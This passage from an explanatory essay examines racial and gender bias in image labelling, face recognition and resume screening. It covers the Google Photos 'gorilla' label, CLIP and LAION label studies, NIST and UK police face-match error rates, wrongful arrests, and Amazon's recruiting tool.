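Developers can apply such costs during training, by giving some examples more weight, or afterwards, when the model chooses a label. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) points out that the second method works with any model and needs no retraining. But it works only if the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate. If the model gives "person" a probability of only 1 in 10,000 for a photo of a person, the expected cost of "gorilla" is 0.1, and the system still applies the insulting label. A model trained on few dark-skinned faces may well make this kind of error.

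Someone also has to anticipate the harmful mistakes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC that teaching a machine why particular mistakes are offensive would take thousands or millions of examples. That seems too pessimistic for a known insult, which needs only one high number in a table of penalties. His objection is stronger when nobody foresaw the mistake. Flickr's software labelled concentration camps "jungle gym", a pair that an engineer probably would not have thought to put in the table.

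Google's own part of this explanation, given by Zunger, covered only missed faces, skin tones and lighting. Two former employees reported the shortage of training pictures eight years later, though Alciné had suspected it in his first tweets, when he asked what sample images Google had collected. The idea that the system counted all errors equally is an outside inference from how classifiers normally work. The shortage of training pictures seems the best-supported cause, since the former employees named it and it would also explain the trouble with skin tones.

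### Changing only the skin

A wrong label on a photograph of a Black person could result from the lighting, the background or the pose rather than skin colour. To rule out these other causes, Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, changed only the skin in the picture, much as a correspondence audit changes only the name.

The test began with a complaint from a Berlin lawyer whose iPhone had put pictures of Black people under "Animal". This was weak evidence, because a White colleague of Kayser-Bril's said her children had also been put under "Animal". Kayser-Bril therefore compared two versions of one illustration. Apple's software labelled both "People", but added "Animals" only for the characters with darker skin. Google Vision, a labelling service sold to other companies, applied the label "Mammals" only to the darker version. With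 other cartoon characters, adding a dark overlay to the skin was enough in most cases for Google to label a human as an animal. An earlier test by the same organisation, AlgorithmWatch, used a picture of a hand holding an infrared thermometer. Google's label was "gun" when the hand was dark and "tool" when the hand had a light overlay.

These results are good evidence that skin colour alone could change a label, but poor evidence of how often it did, because cartoons are not photographs and Kayser-Bril does not say how many characters were tested. A dark overlay also lowers a drawing's contrast and may hide facial features. If so, the label would again have changed because the software missed the face, an error that would still affect dark-skinned people more.

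A Google director called the result "unacceptable" and said that models can learn or even amplify biases in real-world data. Kayser-Bril argues that the animal labels continue two centuries of institutional racism and are not a bug that anyone can fix. But the same article lists several possible causes, including unbalanced training pictures and people who used racist tropes when tagging them, and concludes that only an independent audit could identify the right one. This more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better, because history explains why "animal" is an insult but not which part of the system produced the label.

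### Why a tiny error rate is not enough

Google said in 2025 that Google Photos had more than 1.5 billion monthly users and stored over 9 trillion photos and videos. If 1 percent of these showed a Black person, that would be 90 billion. Software that avoided labelling the person as an ape in 99.99999 percent of them would still apply that insulting label 9,000 times.

Testing is unlikely to reveal an error this rare. If p is the error rate, the chance that a test of n photographs finds no error is

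chance of a clean test = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is one in ten million, a test of one million photographs has about a 90 percent chance of finding no errors, in which case the developers would release the product. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, they would need about 30 million photographs of Black people.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but the 80 pictures from one concert suggest that they are not. When errors cluster, fewer users get insulting labels, but each of them gets many. Clustering also makes testing harder, because a test could contain thousands of well-lit portraits and no dim concert pictures.

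That does not excuse the 2015 error, which was probably far more common than one in ten million, since a 22-year-old found it in his own album within weeks of the release. Wider testing might have caught it. According to a person familiar with the incident who spoke to The New York Times, Google later found a similar error in internal tests, when its Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and fixed it before customers had the feature.

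### Removing the label

Removing a label is equivalent to setting an infinite penalty for using it, because the app then never applies it, however high its score. This stops the insult immediately but doesn't change the model's scores, so a photograph that would have been labelled "gorilla" gets the label with the next-highest score, which could be "person" or "animal".

Two and a half years later, the label was still missing. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 pictures, many of them of animals. Google Photos found pandas and poodles easily but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking these four words. Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked well. When WIRED uploaded 20 pictures of chimpanzees and gorillas, some of them appeared under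 "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". WIRED also uploaded more than 10,000 pictures used in face recognition research. A search for "African american" returned only a picture of a grazing antelope, and a search for "black man" returned black-and-white photographs of men of any race.

The New York Times tried again in 2023 with 44 pictures and four companies' products:

| Product | Result for gorillas and other primates |
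|---|---|
| Google Photos | Nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, but it found lemurs |
| Apple Photos | Also missed most primates but found lemurs; "gorilla" returned only pictures containing the written word, such as a roll of Gorilla Tape |
| Amazon Photos | A search for gorillas returned many kinds of primate |
| Microsoft OneDrive | Nothing for any animal |

Searches for baboons and orangutans had worked when WIRED tested Google Photos in 2018, so Google seems to have widened the block after that. A Google spokesman said that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment, and its reasons are unknown.

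Google's software can probably tell a gorilla from a person by now. When the reporters tested a picture of a gorilla in Google Lens, which uses a photograph to search the web, it did not name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher, guessed that Google and Apple could now separate primates from humans but feared for their reputations.

Margaret Mitchell, who helped found Google's Ethical AI group after the incident, supported the removal, "at least for a while". She argued that people rarely need a label for gorillas and that a mistake does great harm. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the 9 trillion pictures shows a gorilla and the app labels all of these correctly. That would give 90 million useful labels against the 9,000 insults in the earlier example, or 10,000 useful labels for each insult. The label would be excellent by any normal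 measure of accuracy. Whether it is worth having depends on how one weighs the convenience of searching for zoo pictures against the harm to a user who finds people labelled as gorillas, as Alciné did. Mitchell seems right to me about a photo album, where a user can scroll to the gorilla, but removing the label would be a bad way to repair a wildlife camera.

Google says it has worked with experts and diversified its image collections, but users cannot check how this affected the error because the words are blocked. Raising the confidence score required to show a label would be a less drastic fix. Google did this after the thermometer test, keeping the label "gun" but showing it only when the score was very high.

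Facebook responded more drastically to a similar error in 2021. People who watched a video of Black men in a dispute with a White man got an automatic prompt asking whether they wanted to see more videos about primates, according to WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). The Daily Mail had uploaded the video in June 2020, more than a year earlier. Facebook called the prompt "an unacceptable error", turned off the whole feature that made the recommendations and promised to investigate, as Associated Press' *Facebook sorry for ‘primates’ label on video of Black men* reports. The prompt came six years after Google's error had made headlines, so the risk of such a mistake was already known.

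### Image-text models and the choice of labels

Deleting a word works only if the developer controls the list of labels, and users of an image-text model can type any labels they want. CLIP, an image-text model OpenAI presented in 2021, has one network that turns a picture into an embedding and another that does the same for a text. Training on captioned pictures moves each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To label a photograph, CLIP picks the label whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.

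The closeness scores become percentages that add up to 100, so every label competes with all the others:

share of label k = exp(100 × cosine for k) / sum of exp(100 × cosine) over all labels

The factor of 100 makes small differences count. Here is an invented photograph of a ten-year-old boy, first with three labels and then with a fourth:

| Label | Cosine with the photograph | Share without "child" | Share with "child" |
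|---|---|---|---|
| thief | 0.220 | 55% | 7% |
| man | 0.215 | 33% | 4% |
| animal | 0.205 | 12% | 2% |
| child | 0.245 | not offered | 87% |

Both columns use the same model and photograph. In the first, the top label is "thief" because none of the labels describes the boy and "thief" happens to be the closest match.

Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, a study from OpenAI itself, found this effect in real photographs. They gave CLIP 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of faces sorted by race, gender and age. The labels were the collection's seven race categories, each for men and for women, plus "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP had to choose one of the 21. The first two columns of figures are theirs, and the last adds them up:

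| Race category | Crime-related label | Non-human label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% | 30.8% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% | 32.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% | 21.7% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP still made the kind of error Google Photos had made in 2015. It gave non-human labels to Black faces about two and a half times as often as to White ones, a difference far too large to be chance. But it gave crime-related labels to White faces more often than to Black ones, the reverse of the American stereotype. Overall, it gave offensive labels to Black, White and Indian faces about equally often. Quoting the results for only one type of label can therefore make CLIP look biased against either Black or White people.

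The race labels may explain part of this odd result. People who write captions seldom mention that a man is White, so a label naming a White man may match a photograph of one weakly and score below "criminal". A label naming an East Asian woman may match its photographs very well and outscore the insults. This is a guess, and testing it would take a second run with "person" in place of the 14 race labels.

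CLIP's errors also varied by gender and age. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5 percent of male faces, 9.8 percent of female faces, and about 18 percent of people aged 20 or under. Agarwal and colleagues then added the label "child". Among faces aged 10 to 19, the share with a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5 to 14.7 percent. Among people in their thirties, it barely changed, from 13.9 to 13.4 percent. Much of the apparent prejudice against teenagers therefore came from a list with no suitable label for them. The errors could still cause harm, because a shop that used a list of suspicious categories and left out "child" would get the worse results.

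The threshold for keeping a label also matters. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of members of Congress and a list of 300 occupations, and kept every label whose probability was above a set threshold. At 4 percent, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5 percent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An app that shows only the top label for each picture would hide these associations, while a search engine that includes low-ranked matches would show them.

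Agarwal and colleagues describe this work as exploratory and warn that other labels or wording could change the results. A high rate from a list full of insults is weak evidence about ordinary photo albums, since few users offer "criminal" as a category. Nor does a good result on one list guarantee the same on the next list a customer types in.

### More training pictures

In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of a much larger training collection, which might help if too few pictures of Black people caused the 2015 error. They compared image-text models of the same size and design, each trained on one of two public collections of captioned web pictures. LAION-400M has 400 million picture-caption pairs, and LAION-2B-en has about 2.3 billion. They showed the models portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset and offered eight labels,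 "human being" and seven offensive ones such as "criminal".

The larger collection made the results worse. The models became half as likely to choose "human being". They also became twice as likely to link Black women's faces with "criminal" and five times as likely to do so for Black men's faces.

This seriously undermines the belief, which Birhane and colleagues dispute, that more data makes up for bad captions. With enough examples, a model learns to tell cats from dogs even if a few captions in a hundred randomly confuse them, but more data doesn't correct errors that are all in the same direction. If pictures of Black men come disproportionately from crime reports, five times as many pictures from the same sources give the model five times as many examples linking Black men with crime.

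Birhane and colleagues also used a language program to score captions for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, taking 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger one. The share of captions flagged was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger collection. The program is crude. For example, one caption printed in the paper, a plea for a man to burn his trousers, scored 0.517 for aggression, just over the threshold of 0.5. But the same program was used on both collections, so its false positives should affect both about equally, and the increase is probably real.

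However, the hateful captions are probably not the main reason for the change in labels, because a rise of 12 percent seems much too small to explain a fivefold one. A model can learn the same link from neutral captions such as "police arrest suspect", which a hate speech filter would leave in. The two collections may also differ in the kinds of pictures they contain, in which case size alone would not be the cause. It is safest to conclude only that more data from the web can worsen this kind of bias.

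These results are compatible with OpenAI's, in which White faces drew more crime-related labels than Black ones, because the tests used different training data and labels. OpenAI trained CLIP on a private collection and gave it 14 labels that described the people in the pictures by race and gender. As an alternative to the offensive labels, Birhane and colleagues offered only "human being", a phrase that hardly anyone uses to caption a portrait, which made their models more likely to choose an offensive label. The comparison between their two collections is fair because they used the same labels for both, but the rate for any one model depends heavily on which labels are offered.

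Deliberately collecting better pictures has its own difficulties. In 2019 Google tried to add face scans of people with dark skin to the data for a face recognition feature on Android phones, and its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students. Google executives called this "very disturbing".

### Photo search in 2026

CLIP and the LAION models are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current products. Google Photos has also changed. According to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, its newer search, Ask Photos, first shows a page of matching pictures, and Google's Gemini models then narrow the results for complicated questions.

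It is unclear whether Google Photos can now find a gorilla. The latest careful test seems to be the one The New York Times ran in 2023. Museum of Failure's *Google Photos* states that the block was still in place nearly a decade after the incident but reports no test. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, mentions complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a monkey at the zoo. The cause could be the old block, or it could be poor search, which is what the users were complaining about.

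Google Photos still blocks some search words. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported that Ask Photos refused to search a user's own pictures for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana". The user said that the older search returned nothing either. Searching for "hemp" did bring up the pictures, which shows a common weakness of blocked-word lists.

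A system that can refuse is harder to test for bias than CLIP, which always has to choose. Suppose a researcher asks a chat model to describe 1,000 photographs of Black people and 1,000 of White people, with these invented results:

| Response | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 900 | 100 |
| Offensive label | 10 | 30 |
| Acceptable label | 90 | 870 |

Out of all the photographs, 1 percent of those of Black people and 3 percent of those of White people got an offensive label, so the model appears biased against White people. Out of only the photographs the model described, the figures are 10 percent and 3.3 percent, and it appears biased against Black people. The first pair of figures shows how often users see an offensive label. The second is closer to what would happen if the developer relaxed the refusals, although the model may have refused the hardest pictures.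 The refusals are also a social bias, because they leave Black users with a search that mostly doesn't work on pictures of their families.

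## Face recognition and its error rates by race

Face recognition software has to judge whether two photographs show the same person. This is harder than a photo app's task of recognising that a picture shows a person. The software can wrongly match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a missed match). When police are looking for a suspect, a false positive can lead them to an innocent person.

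### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study of bias in face software, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The study did not test face recognition. They collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by skin type, using a scale from dermatology. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 percent (Microsoft) and 34.7 percent (IBM) of darker-skinned women.

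The companies responded quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Microsoft balanced its training pictures and greatly improved its results for Black women. A 2019 follow-up study by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini put Microsoft's new error rate for darker-skinned women at about 1.5 percent.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that gender classification and face recognition work differently, though people often cite these gender classification results as evidence against face recognition. A gender classifier assigns one photograph to a built-in category, while a face matcher compares two photographs and has no category for any particular person. A matcher could therefore correctly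 match two photographs of a woman even if a classifier labeled her as a man in both.

### How matching works

A face matcher works in three steps:

1. It finds the face in each photograph, and a neural network turns each face into an embedding.
2. It compares the two embeddings and calculates a similarity score.
3. It reports a match if the score reaches the threshold.

In training, developers show the network pairs of photographs and adjust its internal numbers so that pairs showing the same person score higher and pairs showing different people score lower. The finished network can then compare people who were not in the training pictures. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, between the owner's stored picture and the face in front of the camera. A police search compares one picture, perhaps from a security camera, with every picture in a database.

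Most systems use the same threshold for everyone. This produces unequal false positives if different people in one group tend to get higher similarity scores than different people in another. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that they average 0.30 in group A and 0.35 in group B. The false positives per 10,000 comparisons are then:

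| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 13.5 | 62 | 4.6 |
| 0.70 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.3 |

A small difference in average scores gives group B almost five times as many false positives as group A. Raising the threshold reduces false positives for both groups but increases the ratio between them. Reporting only the ratio can therefore make a threshold with fewer false positives look worse.

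A threshold of 0.65 for group B alone would make the rates equal in this example. But the police would have to decide which group an unknown suspect belonged to, and they would miss more true matches in group B. Grother and colleagues discuss thresholds tailored to individual users but discount the idea.

Scores can be higher for a group that is rare in the training pictures. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a network whose training pictures include only one Black person. The network would probably learn to identify that person by dark skin, and it would not learn the features that distinguish Black people from one another.

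Poor lighting usually causes false negatives, in which the system misses a true match. An underexposed photograph of someone with dark skin loses detail, so its embedding moves away from those of the same person's other photographs and the similarity score drops below the threshold. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that overexposure can cause the same error for fair-skinned people, as can a camera set at the wrong height for someone very tall or short. Better photography reduces these errors, but false positives occur even with pristine photographs.

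Searching a larger database creates more opportunities for false positives, just as labelling a larger photo collection creates more opportunities for rare errors. If each comparison with a stranger has a one in ten million chance of a false positive, a search of 1.6 million pictures has about a 15 percent chance of producing at least one. For a group whose risk per comparison is five times as high, the chance is about 55 percent. Some search programs don't follow this pattern, because they can use the rest of the database to adjust their scores.

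A dispute over Amazon's Rekognition software shows why the match threshold matters. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, used the software to compare members of Congress with mugshots and got 28 false matches, disproportionately of people of colour. Amazon replied that the group had used the default threshold of 80 percent, while Amazon's documentation recommended 99 percent for police work. Amazon also suggested that the mugshots might have contained too many people of colour. Amazon was right that a test at 80 percent does not measure performance at 99 percent, but a police department that never changes the default is using the software at 80 percent.

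### The American tests

Grother and colleagues ran 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, pictures taken at border crossings, and photos from applications for visas and immigration benefits. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so the researchers used country of birth for the others.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. In American mugshots, false positive rates were highest for Native Americans and also elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

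Several programs from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for White faces. This supports the idea that training pictures are an important cause of racial differences in error rates, since Chinese developers probably use more pictures of East Asian people. However, Grother and colleagues did not test causes or know what pictures the developers had used.

The missed matches fit the explanation based on photography. In mugshots, which follow strict standards for lighting and pose, Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches. In border pictures, which are taken more hastily, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The mugshot result could also be due to differences in the time between photographs, because a longer gap makes a match harder.

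NIST tested searches of a whole database using 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found more false positives for Black women. But a few programs, including one from the French company Idemia and a very accurate one from the Japanese company NEC, showed no detectable differences in false positives.

NIST has continued to test new programs. In its newer tables, it sets each program's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false positive overall, then shows how the rate varies by region of birth, age and sex. The Federation of American Scientists examined the March 2025 tables and found that the most accurate program falsely matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, a ratio of 358 before rounding.

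That number is somewhat misleading. It compares the extremes of 50 groups, some with few photographs, so random error probably inflates it. Wrong names on visa pictures could also create apparent false positives, and may be more common in some countries. The same program's rate for all West Africans was 17 times its rate for Eastern Europeans, a more reliable figure that is still very large. For the ten most accurate programs, the average was about 23 times.

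Not every company has narrowed the relative gap between groups. The Federation of American Scientists followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software. It calculated the ratios of false positives between West Africans and Eastern Europeans, women and men, and older and younger people. All three ratios fell over time for Toshiba, Idemia and the American company ROC, but rose for the Chinese company SenseTime. Even where the ratios rose, the absolute gaps generally shrank because the programs made fewer errors overall.

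Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his company finds error rates differ by race by a factor of only about 1.5. He has a commercial interest in a low number, but he may also be measuring something different. NIST compares high-quality portraits and does not test pictures from security cameras. Some evidence suggests that differences between groups grow as the task gets harder, in which case NIST's tables would understate the differences in the worst cases.

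### The British police database

British police compare pictures of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Until 2025 there was little public evidence about how the search software, made by the German company Cognitec, treated different groups. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned a test of the software, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes that test.

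The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, including police-style portraits, smartphone pictures and selfies. It searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 real custody pictures, divided equally between Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches the database also contained another picture of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not.

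With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns candidates when the right person is not there. The laboratory therefore tried several thresholds:

| Threshold | Correct matches per 1,000 searches for people in the database | Searches with a false positive, per 1,000 for people not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
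| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

At 0.80, the false positives were very unevenly distributed:

| Person in the searched photograph | False positive rate | Searches with a false match, per 10,000 for people not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

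The average error rate for Black people combines very different rates for men and women. Black men had a lower rate than Asian men (5.3 percent), so ranking the groups by race alone would be wrong.

Such rates can make a match much less reliable for one group than for another. Suppose the police run 10,000 searches for Black women, and the woman is in the database in 1,000 of them. The software finds 994 of these women, but it also returns a false match in 891 of the other 9,000 searches, so almost half of the searches that return a match are wrong. In 10,000 searches for White people, again with 1,000 in the database, it returns 987 correct matches and about 4 false ones.

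A false match puts at risk the person whose custody picture comes up, who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the searched photograph. The laboratory estimated the makeup of these false top matches if police searches followed the pattern of arrests and the threshold were 0.70. White men, who make up 69 percent of arrests in its figures, would be 29 percent of the false top matches. Asian men, who make up 7 percent of arrests, would be 27 percent, and Black women, who make up 1 percent of arrests, would be 9 percent.

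At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives but found only 86.9 percent of the Black people in the database, compared with 91.3 percent of White people and 97.9 percent of Asian people. A missed match helps a fugitive but is bad for the victim of a crime or the family of a missing person.

The size of the gap in false positives is uncertain. At 0.80, the margin of error for White people is as large as the rate itself, as one would expect if a single volunteer produced all the false matches. Dividing 5.5 by 0.04 gives a ratio of 138, but a few more errors for White volunteers would have made it much smaller. It is much more certain that White people had a lower rate, since chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tests.

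The real database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, so false positives are probably more common. If its pictures follow the pattern of arrests, it contains roughly 190,000 pictures of Black women, six times as many as the test, and 13 million of White men, more than 400 times as many. This would increase the number of possible false matches much more for White men than for Black women, so the gap may be narrower in practice than in the laboratory.

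### The stricter threshold and the replacement

The Home Office published the results in December 2025 with a reply. In its *Summary* (2025), it acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to incorrectly include some groups. It said that a trained user and an investigating officer check every potential match, and that police treat matches as intelligence, not evidence. It had bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and police had reissued their guidance.

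"Limited" seems too mild. The Home Office also said that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches if that person is in the database. The laboratory found this accuracy only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.75, false positives occurred in 38.5 percent of searches for Black women and 2.4 percent of those for White people. Police therefore appear to normally use a setting at which the bias is large.

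Police leaders had known about the problem for more than a year. According to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, they received the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a match. The share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The council acknowledged in its own documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias.

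The forces' complaint had some basis. Security camera pictures score lower than good portraits, so a strict threshold could lose many more correct matches than it did in the laboratory. But the published figures do not show how many of the lost potential matches were correct. Without that number, the police had a weak case for returning to a setting they knew to be biased.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that the replacement, made by Idemia, had no errors on the same photographs across a wide range of thresholds. It found the right person in all 3,513 searches that had a correct match and returned no false matches in the others. Above that range, differences between demographic groups reappeared. At a threshold strict enough to miss 5 percent of true matches overall, it found 95.3 percent of Black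 men and 90.2 percent of Black women.

This is a great improvement, but a perfect score on good photographs does not guarantee one on blurred pictures. Even if the 3,914 searches were independent, a system with a false positive rate of about 8 in 10,000 would have a one in twenty chance of making no errors. The choice of threshold will matter as much as before, and police who want more leads will again have a reason to lower it.

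Regulators have since put pressure on the police and the Home Office. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had paused its live face recognition, which scans passers-by, because of possible accuracy and bias risks.

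CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, summarises a report by the police inspectorate. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match. That is well above the 56 percent before the brief change in 2024, so the stricter threshold was almost certainly not in general use. The inspectors found that some officers relied on possible matches without enough checks, and that forces did not always record their searches.

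In November 2026 the government announced that it would introduce a law on police face recognition and create an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026).

### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The true number is probably higher, since a suspect may never learn that the police used face recognition. In the best-documented cases, both the software and the investigators made serious mistakes:

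| Person arrested | The software's part | The investigators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Matched him to a poor surveillance picture with his supposed face in shadow | Had an employee of the shop's insurer, who had not witnessed the theft, pick him from a set of photographs; did not check his alibi |
| Christopher Gatlin | Matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face | Steered the victim towards identifying him; had no corroborating evidence |
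| Porcha Woodruff | Falsely matched her to a carjacking suspect | Detained her for 11 hours when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the footage was not |
| Trevis Williams | Falsely identified him as a possible suspect | Arrested him after the victim picked his photograph, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described |

Without the false matches, the police would probably never have considered these people, but a basic check could have cleared each of them. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail because of a picture that no one could have expected to give a reliable match.

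Asking a witness to confirm a match is a weaker check than it seems. A search of a million faces picks out the people who look most like the culprit, so a witness is unusually likely to mistake an innocent person it finds for the culprit. The same problem affects officers who review the pictures. Studies cited by the Federation of American Scientists show that people fail to catch many of the software's errors and are worse at recognising faces of other races than of their own. An alibi, phone record or difference in height is better evidence because it does not depend on the face. Detroit now requires police to have corroborating evidence before they put a face recognition match in a line-up.

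The nine cases do not show how much of the racial disparity comes from the software, because Black people might appear more often in mugshot databases and police might search for Black suspects more often. White people are also at risk. Police jailed a White grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

Shops have made similar mistakes. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters, mainly in neighbourhoods where most people were not White. The company included low-quality pictures in its database and did not teach employees that alerts could be wrong. Staff followed, confronted and searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later banned Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years. More accurate software would have reduced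 the false alerts, but Black and Asian customers would still have faced more of them because of the stores Rite Aid chose.

By November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database, according to Wilding and Boffey. Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match, and some wrongful arrests could have gone unnoticed because records of the searches are incomplete.

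## Resume ranking by learned similarity

An employer with thousands of applications for one job can have software rank them and then read only the top of the list. Some ranking programs learn from the employer's own past decisions. Others rank resumes by how similar their text is to the job description, so they need no hiring records. Both kinds can disadvantage people because of race or gender, but for different reasons.

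### Learning from past hires

To train a screener on past hires, developers give it old applications and a record of whom the employer hired. Training sets a weight for each feature of a resume, such as a word, a degree or a job title, so that the total score predicts the employer's decision. The program has no other information about who would do the job well. If managers turned down capable women, the program can learn to give women low scores because those scores match the managers' decisions.

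Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied in the past, and the employer hired 80 of the men and 10 of the women. The word "women's" appeared on 40 of the resumes, and the employer hired two of those applicants, or 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent of everyone else. A program trained on these records learns to score resumes with that word lower, even if the records don't list anyone's gender.

Amazon built a tool that worked roughly like this, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, using resumes Amazon received over ten years, mostly from men. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical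 jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down resumes that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured".

The usual explanation, that most of the old resumes came from men, is incomplete. If Amazon had hired the same share of female applicants as of male applicants, the word "women's" would not have predicted rejection, however few women applied. Either Amazon had hired a smaller share of the women, or the models favored applicants who resembled past employees, so any word that was rare on those employees' resumes could count against an applicant. Dastin's account is consistent with both.

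Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but it could not be sure that they would not find other terms to penalize. It disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because the tool also recommended unqualified people, almost at random. Dastin documents gender bias but reports nothing about race. According to his sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

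Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested screening programs on nearly 90,000 applications that a Fortune 500 company had received over 40 months, according to MIT Sloan. Li told MIT Sloan that the ordinary method of learning from past outcomes would improve hiring rates but virtually eliminate Black and Hispanic candidates. A likely reason is that a company learns little about groups it rarely interviews, so the program never receives the evidence that would raise their scores. The researchers' own program selected some applicants in order to gather information about them. It would have led the company to interview twice as many people from under-represented minorities, and it more than doubled the predicted hiring yield, although it gave no weight to diversity.

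### Why deleting race or gender leaves proxies

Deleting names, pronouns and any mention of race or gender may not remove bias, because other features can act as proxies, which carry information about group membership without stating it. A women's college is a proxy for gender, and a neighbourhood can be a proxy for race.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, measured how much information about gender remains in applicants' biographies after names, pronouns and titles are removed. They used nine models to turn the short biographies in 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles into embeddings, then trained a classifier to guess each applicant's gender from them. The classifier was right at least 97 percent of the time with the original biographies and 75 to 80 percent of the time with the edited ones,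 compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

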